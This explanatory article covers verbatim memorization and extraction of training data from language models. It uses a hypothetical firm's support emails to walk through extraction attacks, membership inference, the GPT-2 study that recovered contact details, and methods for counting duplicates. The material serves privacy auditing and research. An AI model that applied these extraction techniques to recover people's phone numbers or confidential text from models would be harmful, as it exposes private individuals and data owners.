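# Repeated Text in Fine-Tuning Data and Verbatim Extraction from Language Models

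## Repeated text, fine-tuning and what extraction means

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer first trains a base model on a vast body of general text. Companies often adapt such a model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own text. The fine-tuned model may later output parts of that collection word for word, and it is most likely to output passages that occur many times in it.

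In a hypothetical example, a firm fine-tunes a model on 20,000 old support emails so that it can draft replies. About 18,000 of the emails end with the same legal footer. One support agent's signature, which includes her direct phone number, appears at the bottom of 900. A customer disputing a refund gave his mobile number in 40 messages, and another customer gave hers once. The firm wants to know which of these texts a stranger could get the fine-tuned model to reproduce by prompting it.

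In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a controlled experiment close to this case, adding email addresses and phone numbers to fine-tuning data a known number of times. They tested the same 50 items at each count on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and extracted none after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. More copies led to more extraction, but two of the other models they tested needed far more copies, so ten is not a universal threshold.

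### What training does with a repeated passage

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, the software picks one, adds it to the end and goes round again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

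Because the token probabilities multiply, a modest gain on each token can make a long passage much more likely to appear in full. If every correct token of a 50-token footer has probability 0.9, and the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will produce the whole footer about once in 200 attempts. If each probability rises to 0.99, it will do so about 60% of the time.

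Training raises those probabilities by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the product above, usually averaged over the tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the optimal solution to this task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. In practice, models fall well short of this because their capacity is limited and they are trained on most text only a few times.

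The mechanics are simple. Training takes a small batch of $m$ examples, works out which change to the model's internal numbers (its weights, $\theta$) would lower the loss on that batch, and makes a small step in that direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(x_j,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one full pass over the data, and fine-tuning often runs for several epochs.

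Over three epochs, training presents the firm's footer 54,000 times. Nearly every batch contains it, and each step makes the same tokens more likely after the same context, so the effects add up. A number that a customer gave once appears only three times, with hundreds of steps on other text in between, and nothing else in the data reinforces its digits. Training does reinforce what one-off emails have in common, such as greetings, grammar and the product's name, which is what the firm wanted.

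An early experiment tracked this build-up and decay during training. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) put a sentence containing a random nine-digit number near the start of a file of financial news. They turned off shuffling so that training reached the sentence at the same point in every epoch, and after each batch they measured how strongly the model favoured that number over others. The measure jumped at the batch containing the sentence, then drifted, mostly downwards, until the next epoch, but lost only part of the gain. After one epoch the planted number was about eight times more likely than a random alternative, and after three epochs anyone with access to the model could find it with less than a hundredth of the guesses needed without it.

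The network in that experiment was tiny and of an older design, so the exact shape of the curve may not carry over to later models, but a related pattern does appear in them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that examples from late in training tended to leave a more detectable trace than examples from early on. When a passage keeps recurring, each repetition reinforces it before the effect of the previous one has faded.

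Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab took partly trained models and continued training them with a chosen sequence injected at a fixed frequency, then compared the results with copies trained without the sequence. They concluded that verbatim memorization takes a non-trivial number of repetitions. They also found that better models memorize more, and that shuffling a sequence's tokens makes it harder to memorize for models that have already learned the structure of the language.

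### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Suppose the firm gives its finished model the opening of one of the refund customer's emails, and his number does not appear in the output. The model may still contain the number, and the number may still have affected training.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes memorization as a trained model assigning unusually high probability to a particular training sequence, which indicates that its weights encode information about that sequence. Extraction means getting the memorized text out by prompting. Membership inference means judging from the model's behaviour whether a text was in the training data. People who do this already have the text, so they learn only whether the model was trained on it.

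*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that successful extraction implies memorization, and that memorization implies the text was in the training data. Neither implication holds in reverse. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues compared passages from books in the training data with passages from a comparable book outside it. The comparison supported a claim of memorization for some 50-token continuations that the model would generate with a probability as low as $10^{-27}$. The weights hold a trace of such a passage, but no feasible number of attempts would extract it.

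A membership attack can also identify training texts that are very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues used one of the strongest known membership attacks on a model with 140 million parameters and took the 1,000 texts that the attack rated likeliest to be training data. Of these, 713 were, but the researchers could extract none of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. That model trained for one epoch on general web text, so heavily repeated fine-tuning data could behave differently. In their fine-tuning experiments, however, Noor and colleagues also tested whether a recent membership score could predict which training items would be extracted. It scored 0.544, where 0.5 is chance, although measures based on loss did somewhat better, at about 0.69.

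An audit can also pass a model from which text can be extracted. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che (2026) considered two formal quantities, how much a model's score on an example depends on that example having been in training and how likely an attacker is to extract a secret, and proved that neither controls the other. Che then built a case with billion-parameter models in which one particular prompt recovered a text verbatim, although the usual loss-based audits passed the model as clean. This is consistent with the chain of implications above, because "memorization" there means whatever the weights encode, and an audit score is only one imperfect measure of that.

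A matching output can also be misleading evidence of memorization. The Stanford AI Lab researchers prompted Pythia 6.9B, an openly documented model, with part of a list of medical abbreviations, and it continued with text that occurs only once in its training data. That single occurrence does not explain the match, because an earlier version of the model, saved before training reached the passage, produced the same continuation. A model that has processed enough medical text can predict abbreviations and their expansions. The remedy is to run the same test on a matched control, a comparable passage from outside the training data. This check is especially important for the firm's legal footer, because standard legal wording is common on the web and the base model may have been able to complete the footer before the firm did any training.

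Lawyers define extraction a little differently. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) use "extraction" only when a user sets out to obtain the copy, and "regurgitation" when a model outputs a near-exact copy, whatever the user intended. The user's intention may decide a lawsuit, but it matters less to a firm measuring its own risk, because the same phone number is exposed either way.

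### Planted secrets and the GPT-2 study

Research on the problem began with secrets that experimenters planted in training data. *The Secret Sharer* (USENIX Security, 2019) introduced the term "canary" for a passage planted this way. The researchers added one sentence with a made-up US social security number to about five megabytes of news text and trained a small model on it. Given the sentence's opening words and the first three digits, the model produced the other six.

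They then looked for real secrets in the emails that US regulators released after investigating the energy company Enron. They trained a separate model on the mail of each employee who had sent a card number or social security number. They recovered three of ten such secrets, using a search guided by the model's output probabilities. The same paper proposed the exposure score, which measures how a planted passage ranks against alternatives that were never in the data.

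Those models were small, and the attackers knew what they were looking for. The 2021 study of GPT-2 removed both limits. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for about 12 epochs on 40 gigabytes of web pages. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from it, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of web text. They then ranked the samples to find those to which GPT-2 gave a suspiciously high probability, for instance by comparing it with a smaller model's probability or with how well an ordinary file compressor could shrink the text. They picked 1,800 samples from the top of these rankings and checked them by web search and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data.

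The researchers confirmed 604 distinct memorized examples. News made up the largest group, with 109. Another 54 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The hit rate of about one in three is a poor measure of how often GPT-2 reproduced its training data in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected the most suspicious samples. The 604 examples are about 0.1% of everything they generated, a share they consider a very loose lower bound.

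Their first, cruder attempt, which ranked samples only by probability, shows more about repetition. It found the full text of the MIT licence, a standard notice for free software, and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples in that run were copies of those guidelines. All the memorized text they identified this way had probably appeared many times in the training data, and they found rarer text only after refining the method.

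### k-eidetic memorization

To separate the MIT licence from somebody's home address, Carlini and colleagues needed a definition that took account of rarity. They call a string $s$ *k-eidetic memorized* if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most $k$ of the training examples $X$:

$$|\{x\in X : s\subseteq x\}|\le k$$

Here, $s$ can be "extracted" if there is a prefix for which $s$ is the model's most likely continuation or, in practice, the one that a normal way of generating text produces. A small $k$ is more worrying because text from one or two documents is more likely to be something nobody meant the model to retain. The licence qualifies only for a $k$ in the thousands.

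The definition counts documents rather than occurrences, which has caused some confusion because a string with $k=1$ can still appear many times in training. The GPT-2 study lists random-looking strings that it extracted although each appeared in only one web page. These strings occurred between 10 and 311 times within their pages, so even the least repeated one would have appeared about 120 times over roughly 12 epochs of training.

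The support emails show that $k$ can differ greatly from the number of times a model is trained on a passage. If each email is one example, the refund customer's number has $k=40$. If the firm instead joins all his messages into one long example, $k$ drops to 1, though training still presents the number 40 times per epoch and his privacy is no different.

In a company's fine-tuning data, a text can have a large $k$ and still be secret. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an unreleased product whose name staff mention constantly in private. On the open web, by contrast, text that appears on thousands of pages is usually public in every sense, so a large $k$ suggests that a leak would do little damage. For a private collection, it is best to use $k$ only to describe how widely the text is spread through the files, and to judge its sensitivity separately.

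### Who a leak can harm

The people named in the data have the most obvious stake. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-2 reproduced the work address, email, phone and fax number of a man it calls Peter W. His details were already on six web pages, but he had put them there for a purpose, and a customer service chatbot that gave them to a stranger would be using them for a different one. Privacy scholars call this a breach of contextual integrity. Because the refund customer gave his number to only one company and never published it, he is worse off than Peter W.

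In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles and could reproduce long stretches of them. OpenAI replied that prompting a model to reproduce articles was misuse. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it under US copyright law, even if no one ever extracts the work, though they leave open whether such a copy infringes. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) observes that courts have diverged on these questions.

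A leak can also harm the owner of the data, here the firm itself, even if the leaked text is neither personal nor protected by copyright. The firm's emails may contain prices, product plans or a client's confidential business, which it may have promised to keep secret.

A leaked licence and a leaked phone number can therefore each count as one extraction, even though the harms are very different. The MIT licence is public and is meant to be distributed with the software it covers. Any harm would come from leaving it out. When GPT-2 reproduced source code word for word, Carlini and colleagues could almost never get it to output the accompanying authorship notices or terms of use. Revealing a phone number to the wrong person once is enough to cause harm. If the firm pools everything it extracts into a single percentage, its 18,000 footers will obscure the one customer whose number was extracted.

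## Counting how often a model saw a passage

The firm's refund customer gave his mobile number in 40 messages. Suppose he typed it with spaces in 25 of them, with hyphens in 12 and as one unbroken string in 3. A search for the version with spaces finds only 25 of the 40 copies, and a tool that looks for duplicate emails finds none because no two of his messages are alike. Three epochs of fine-tuning turn the 40 copies into 120 presentations, or fewer if the training software cut off some messages before the number.

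The copy count is the number of times a passage occurs in the training files under a stated matching rule. The presentation count is the number of times the model was trained on it. In an experiment with planted passages, the researchers set both numbers. With real files, they have to work out the presentation count in steps, and their choices can change the result severalfold.

### Choosing the unit and normalising the text

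The unit counted can be a whole document, a paragraph, a sentence or a fixed window of tokens. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, notes that "duplicate" has no clear definition. It can mean a copy of a whole document, a document in which only the header or footer differs, or a largely original document containing boilerplate that recurs throughout the collection. The support emails are original messages with boilerplate at the end, so counting whole emails would miss nearly all their repetition.

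Longer units produce lower counts, because every extra token is another chance for two copies to differ. Very short units produce counts that are too high, because they also match other text. The phrase "thank you for contacting us" may occur 15,000 times, but that doesn't show how often the firm's footer occurs. For measuring extraction, the natural unit is the prefix and target together, as used in the later test. A short secret such as a phone number also needs its own count, since it can follow many different prefixes.

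Normalising the text means removing differences that do not matter to the person counting. Typical steps are to convert everything to lower case, replace curly quotation marks with straight ones, collapse line breaks and double spaces into single spaces, and strip the marks that email programs put in front of quoted lines. For phone numbers, the firm can delete everything except the digits, so that all 40 occurrences of the refund customer's number are counted.

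However, the model is trained on the original text, in which "Refund" and "refund" can be different tokens. A normalised count therefore groups passages that were slightly different sequences in training. Both the raw-token count and the normalised count are worth keeping, with the copies counted only after normalising treated as near-duplicates.

### Finding exact repeats with a suffix array

Comparing every email with every other would take about 200 million comparisons for the firm's 20,000 emails, and each would have to allow for a match starting at any position. A suffix array avoids this. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end, so a text of $N$ tokens has $N$ suffixes. The software joins all the documents into one long text, sorts its suffixes into dictionary order and records where each one starts. That list of starting positions is the suffix array.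 Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, illustrate it with the word "banana", using letters in place of tokens:

| Place in sorted order | Starts at letter | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 4 | ana |
| 3 | 2 | anana |
| 4 | 1 | banana |
| 5 | 5 | na |
| 6 | 3 | nana |

Every occurrence of a string begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "ana" are in places 2 and 3, so "ana" occurs twice. To count any string, the software finds the first and last matching places by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 23 halvings for a collection of 6 million tokens.

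A program can also use the same list to find repeated passages without being told which ones to search for. It reads down the list once, comparing each suffix with the next, and records a repeat wherever two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens. An 80-token footer contains 31 different 50-token windows, and if the footer occurs 900 times, so does each window. The program should merge these windows into one passage with 900 copies before anyone totals the results.

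Lee and colleagues chose 50 tokens as the minimum length, and many later projects did the same. In a benchmark made of single news sentences, 90% of the entries were shorter than that, so the search could not flag them even when a whole sentence recurred. It would also miss the refund customer's phone number, which is too short. The firm has to look for short secrets directly, by listing every string in its files that has the form of a phone number and counting how often each one appears.

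Suffix arrays also work at the scale of a base model's training data. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Their software takes under 20 milliseconds on average to count a string in one of these corpora, RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, so an index of the firm's emails, at 300 tokens each, would take about 42 megabytes.

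Infini-gram stores tokens, so a count depends on how the query is tokenized. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count mentions of medical diagnoses, notes that a leading space or a capital letter changes the tokens and therefore the count. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) indexes raw bytes, so its counts do not depend on the tokenizer, but they are still case-sensitive.

### Why an exact count is a floor

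Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count how often sentences from six classic novels appear in the training data of two openly documented model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The paper tests whether a model's loss on a sentence reflects its exposure to it, but also carefully examines the counts themselves. An exact search misses editions with curly quotation marks or different line breaks because their token sequences differ, so the model may have seen a sentence more often than the count shows.

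Exact matching undercounts the copies of a passage, and the undercount tends to grow with the passage's length. Nik Khah took twelve spans from the middles of the novels and extended each one word by word, from 6 words to 40. Most kept the same count up to 40 words, which suggests that the corpus contains whole copies of the books with identical text. For a minority, the count fell about tenfold somewhere past 25 words, where the formatting of the copies began to differ, and one span's count reached zero by the tenth word. A paragraph of 140 words typically had a count of zero, although both corpora certainly contain many copies of these books. Nik Khah therefore used sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to be unique to one book and short enough for exact matching to find.

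A count of zero can also mean that the search failed. An index that is offline or receives a badly formed query returns no result, which software can easily record as zero. Nik Khah began every batch of queries with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded the batch if the search found no copies of them. The firm could do the same with its legal footer.

Even a correct count of zero means only that the exact wording is absent. Nik Khah changed a word or two in each of twelve famous lines to make sentences that no corpus should contain, then looked them up. Two of the twelve were already in the corpus because other people had written the same variants.

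### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash and edit distance

Many copies differ by a name, a date or a comma. Lee and colleagues found two web pages advertising flights that were identical except for the airports, the countries, a month and the number of flights a week. Such pages can share most of their text without sharing 50 tokens in a row.

MinHash is a fast way to find them. It reduces each document to the set of all its overlapping runs of $n$ tokens, called $n$-grams. Lee and colleagues used runs of five. The similarity of two documents with sets $A$ and $B$ is the share of runs that they have in common, known as the Jaccard index:

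$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Computing this for every pair would again take too long, so MinHash estimates it from short summaries. A hash function assigns each five-token run a random-looking number that is always the same for that run, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number in each document. Every distinct run in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number across both, and the documents' minimums match exactly when the run with that number is in both. The probability of a match is therefore $J$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minimums, called its signature, and the share of positions at which two signatures match estimates $J$.

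To avoid comparing all the signatures with each other, the software cuts each one into $r$ groups of $b$ numbers and looks only at pairs that agree on at least one whole group. For two documents with similarity $s$, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-s^b)^r$$

Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20, which gives a pair with similarity 0.8 a more than 99% chance of becoming a candidate. The chance is about 30% at similarity 0.7 and well under 0.1% at 0.5. They then computed each candidate pair's edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. They kept pairs whose edit distance was less than a fifth of the longer text's length.

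Small changes lower the Jaccard index sharply. A 100-token passage has 96 five-token runs. If a near-duplicate differs in four tokens, spaced well apart, each change alters five runs, so the two passages share 76 runs out of 116 distinct ones. Their similarity is 0.66, although 96% of their tokens match. Under the settings above, such a pair has only about a 9% chance of reaching the edit-distance check.

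Hashing methods can also report false duplicates. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which describes a large multilingual corpus, reports that a related method called SimHash matched long documents that were not near-duplicates, because long documents tend to look alike when a program ignores the order of their contents. The paper used a suffix array instead for documents above 6,000 characters.

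A firm with a few million tokens of fine-tuning data does not need these shortcuts. It can take each passage it is worried about, slide a window of the same length across every email, and compute the edit distance at each position. This can find a near-copy of a footer at the end of an otherwise original email, which comparing whole documents cannot.

### How much a near-duplicate adds

Finding the near-duplicates leaves open how to count them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured the effect of near-duplicates in a fine-tuning experiment. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and planted each one in a different public-domain book. Each passage appeared ten times in its book, once in the original wording and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a French and English model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the 100 books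 for one epoch.

The researchers measured memorization by running a membership test on the original wordings and on 100 similar passages that the model had never seen. They scored the test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen planted passage above a randomly chosen unseen one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A single copy gave an AUC of 0.59, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. When four tokens were replaced in each of the other nine copies, the AUC was still 0.87. With 32 replaced, almost a third of the passage, it was 0.68, clearly higher than for a single copy. The model had combined information from overlapping versions, which the researchers call mosaic memory.

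Their tests also show that a search can easily miss such copies. When they spread the four replacements evenly through the passage, the AUC was 0.86, and the longest stretch that any two versions shared averaged about 41 tokens, too short for a 50-token exact search to find. The calculation above shows that MinHash would usually miss these copies too, so both standard methods can overlook near-duplicates that the model memorizes almost as well as exact ones.

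An AUC is hard to use in a count, because it levels off as it approaches 1. In a later paper, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, converted it into a number of copies. They trained additional models on one exact copy of each passage, then two, and so on, and found how many exact copies produced the same AUC as a given mixture of the original and its near-duplicates. If that number is $\nu_{\text{eq}}$ and the mixture has $n$ versions including the original, then each near-duplicate is worth

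$$\rho=\frac{\nu_{\text{eq}}-1}{n-1}$$

exact copies, a quantity they call the exact duplicate equivalent. In one run with ten tokens replaced, the original and nine near-duplicates matched 6.36 exact copies, so each near-duplicate was worth about 0.6 of one.

The experiment used four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters: GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2. With ten tokens in a hundred replaced, $\rho$ was between 0.60 and 0.65, and with half replaced it was between 0.13 and 0.19. For GPT-Neo, $\rho$ was about 0.8 with five tokens replaced. Inserting one random token after every 20 original ones still left $\rho$ at 0.83. Changing the order of tokens had a larger effect, and reversing just 10% of the token pairs lowered $\rho$ to about 0.53.

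The learning rate had a large effect on the AUC but hardly changed $\rho$, which suggests that the weights might carry over to other training runs. But every mixture included one exact copy of the original, so these experiments do not show what near-duplicates do alone.

Natural data contains many near-duplicates. For the 2024 paper, Shilov and colleagues took 2,000 passages that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in The Pile, a large public training corpus, and searched for copies with a few tokens changed. Nearly 30% of the passages had at least one near-duplicate that differed by no more than four tokens. For 10% of the passages, near-duplicates outnumbered exact copies, so a passage with 32 exact copies would appear more than 64 times if near-duplicates were included. These figures are underestimates because the researchers searched only among passages that occurred at least twice.

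Near-duplicates are a problem for research that relates extraction to natural copy counts. If a passage has 32 exact copies and 40 near-duplicates, a study that counts only the exact copies will attribute the effect of both to them. A repetition-extraction curve based on such passages will therefore overstate the effect of each copy. Planted passages avoid this problem, provided that the researchers do not also plant near-duplicates.

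### What an exact copy adds to its near-duplicates

Adding an exact copy of a passage to fine-tuning data can have a detectable effect even when the data already contains near-duplicates, though the effect is harder to detect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested this on news articles, which often appear on several sites with small edits. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, independently varying whether the data included the exact article and whether it included the near-duplicates. A membership test detected the addition of the exact article with an AUC of 0.87 when the near-duplicates were absent and 0.75 when they were present.

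An exact copy seems to have a detectable effect beyond that of its near-duplicates because the model is trained to predict text. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by keeping the same articles and related versions but changing the training task. A test detected the exact copy perfectly when the model learned to predict the articles' tokens, but barely better than chance (AUC 0.53) when it learned to sort the articles into categories. The exact copy count is therefore worth reporting separately, even for a passage with many near-duplicates.

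The same study suggests that a model's behaviour is an unreliable basis for estimating how often it saw a passage. Liu and colleagues calibrated a standard membership test to wrongly label 1% of absent articles as present when the training data contained no near-duplicates of them. When the data did contain near-duplicates of an absent article, the test labelled that article as present 99.7% of the time. A firm therefore needs to search its training files to find out whether they included a particular email.

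Researchers disagree about whether text with the same meaning but different wording should count at all. Shilov and colleagues (2026) found that shared meaning mattered little. Paraphrases by three language models were worth between 0.13 and 0.34 of an exact copy, and more when they kept more of the original word sequences. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised the value only from 0.54 to 0.65. In the news experiment, paraphrases also had a much smaller effect than near-duplicates with shared wording. But in the GPT-2 experiment, which trained for several epochs, Liu and colleagues detected the presence of paraphrases with an AUC of 0.89. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, report that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. The low weights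 for paraphrases come from models of at most a few billion parameters, so they may not apply to much larger ones.

### Verbatim completion without an exact copy

A model can reproduce a passage word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that the model could complete word for word when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

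For every such passage they investigated, the researchers found near-duplicates that had escaped deletion. One passage was the opening of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting that version leaves many others in the data. They then tried a much stricter filter, which removed any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The share of passages that the new model completed dropped to about 1%. Most of these were predictable, such as a list of months or a table of bulk discounts, so the model could continue them without having memorized them.

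They also showed that fine-tuning can teach a model a text without presenting it intact. They picked recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a blog post about a quantum chip, and generated up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In some versions they replaced tokens at random, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens almost completely. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce a text after fine-tuning on versions in which half the tokens were random. Cutting the text into short overlapping pieces worked much less well, and the models mostly failed to reassemble it from pieces of 25 tokens.

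Few companies would corrupt their files like this on purpose, but scanning errors, automatic transcripts and inconsistent capitals have a similar effect. If the firm had scanned the same letter 200 times with different errors each time, an exact search for any one version might find only one copy, even though the fine-tuned model might have memorized the letter.

### From copies to presentations

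Multiplying the number of copies in the data by the number of epochs is the easy part, as long as each epoch includes all the data. Some runs stop partway through an epoch, and some go through one source more often than another. The configuration file should show whether a run did either.

Training software also sets a maximum length for each example. Shilov and colleagues, for instance, used 2,048 tokens. Some programs discard any text beyond the limit, which in a long email includes the footer. Others join all the texts and cut them into equal blocks, which preserves every token but can put a prefix in one block and its target in the next. When the training data consists of prompts and responses, many programs compute the loss only on the responses. If the firm trains its model to write the agent's reply to a customer's email, a phone number in the customer's email is only context, so training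 does not directly reward the model for predicting it. Any repetition of the number in an agent's reply still counts in full.

All these effects reduce the presentation count, whereas missed near-duplicates make the exact count understate exposure. The safest procedure is to count the passage's occurrences in the tokens the software actually feeds to the model, excluding tokens on which it computes no loss.

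The base model may also have seen common wording such as the legal footer. If the developer has published the base model's training data and someone has indexed it, the firm can count how often the footer appears in it. That count may be incomplete. For example, Nik Khah notes that the infini-gram index for OLMo-2 omits the separate data used in a final stage of training, so a count would miss any copies there.

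Most developers do not publish their data, and Nik Khah's counts suggest that a public corpus is a poor substitute. For 747 sentences from the novels, the rank correlation between the counts in the two corpora was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 would mean unrelated orders. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about 100 times in OLMo-2's data and about ten times in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred 5 times in OLMo-2's and 14 times in Pythia's. The counts matched better for famous lines, which were common in both. A public corpus may therefore show that some standard legal wording is very common, but it is a poor guide to how often a particular closed model saw an ordinary sentence.

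Adding copies of a passage in the base model's training data to the fine-tuning total would be a mistake, because the model trained on them at a different learning rate and has since trained on much other text. Those copies belong in a separate column, next to the result of a test of whether the base model can already complete the passage.

### A worked count

Suppose the firm's returns desk has its own 60-token footer, which appears in 42 emails. The wording is identical in 30 of them. The desk sent the other 12 after moving office, so five tokens in the middle of the footer give a different address. The firm fine-tunes for three epochs without truncating any of the emails.

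| Matching rule | Copy count | Presentations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole emails | No repeats | No repeats |
| Exact match of the full footer | 30 | 90 |
| Exact matches, plus near-copies at 0.7 each | 38.4 | About 115 |
| Exact match of the 27 tokens before the address | 42 | 126 |

Whole-document matching fails because the bodies of the emails differ. If each email has 300 tokens, two of them with the same footer have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.1, so MinHash does not help either. A suffix array finds the 30 identical footers. It does not count the 12 near-copies as matches, because the new address leaves no shared stretch longer than 28 tokens. Adding them with a weight of 0.7 gives

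$$3\times(30+0.7\times 12)=115.2$$

The weight is a rough estimate from the mosaic memory results. Five changed tokens out of 60 is about 8%, and GPT-Neo's values were about 0.8 for 5% and 0.65 for 10%. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives a range of 60% to 80% for text with 10% of its content modified.

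Those values come from membership tests, so the figure of 115 is only illustrative for extraction. Shilov and colleagues also ran a smaller extraction test. They gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each passage and scored how similar its greedy output was to the real continuation. The average score was 0.06 after one copy, 0.18 after ten exact copies, and 0.11 after one exact copy and nine near-duplicates with ten tokens replaced. The nine near-duplicates therefore raised the score about two fifths as much as nine more exact copies did. Shilov and colleagues concluded that near-duplicates contribute to extraction much as they do to membership inference. However, the scores varied widely between passages and included partial matches, so they can't be used to weight near-duplicates for verbatim extraction either.

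A single weight also does not account for where the copies differ. All 42 footers reinforce the 27 tokens before the address. After those tokens, training presents the old address 90 times and the new one 36 times. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, which will probably be the start of the old address, so someone who prompts the model with the beginning of the footer may never see the new one.

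## Testing extraction: prompt, passage length and matching rule

If the firm prompts its model with the opening of the returns desk's footer, the model will probably continue with the old address. A tester will record that output as a success if the prompt came from one of the 30 emails with the old address, but as a failure if it came from one of the 12 newer emails, even though the prompt and the output are identical. An extraction rate therefore depends on which training example the tester takes the prompt from, how much text the model has to reproduce, and how closely the output has to match.

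### The standard greedy test

In the standard test, a tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a target, often of 50 tokens each. The model receives the prefix and generates as many tokens as the target contains, and the tester checks whether the generated tokens are the same as the target. Most testers use greedy decoding, so each prefix needs only one run.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains $k$ tokens directly followed by $s$, and the model outputs $s$ when prompted with those $k$ tokens under greedy decoding. Their target strings were 50 tokens long, or about 25 words in their data.

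A random sample of passages will contain hardly any heavily repeated text, so it is a poor way to measure the effect of repetition. Carlini and colleagues therefore sorted passages into narrow bands by number of copies and drew 1,000 passages of each length from each band. The firm could do the same on a smaller scale, testing 50 passages that occur once, 50 that occur two to five times, and so on.

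Tests for personal details need an extra precaution, because if a phone number appears in both halves of a passage, the model can copy it from the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes tests on models fine-tuned on 10,000 samples from the Enron emails. (Diffusion language models fill in missing tokens in varying order, instead of always writing from left to right.) For the prefix-only tests, the researchers chose 100-token snippets with no personal details in the first 50 tokens and at least one in the last 50.

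The prompt should also have the same form as the training text. If the firm trained its model on customers' emails followed by agents' replies, a prompt that starts halfway through a reply may fail only because nothing in training looked like it. The tester should cut the passage at a token boundary in the original training sequence, because cutting the plain text and tokenizing the pieces again can produce different tokens around the cut.

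### The probability of a target

Greedy decoding can miss a target that the model is quite likely to produce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. Given the correct preceding tokens, the model ranked every token of a 50-token target first except the 37th, which it ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different 37th token and never returned to the target. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities had a 16.2% chance of producing the complete target in a single attempt.

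Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the probability of the target $z$ itself. This probability, $p_z$, is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, given the prefix. The software computes it by running the model once over the prefix and target and reading off the probability of each target token, without generating any text.

An attempt fails with probability $1-p_z$. Over $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is therefore

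$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

To reach a chance of at least $p$, someone needs

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

attempts. In the Pythia example, 17 attempts give a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed results matched the calculated ones. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for diffusion models, multiplying the probability of each token at the step where the model fills it in.

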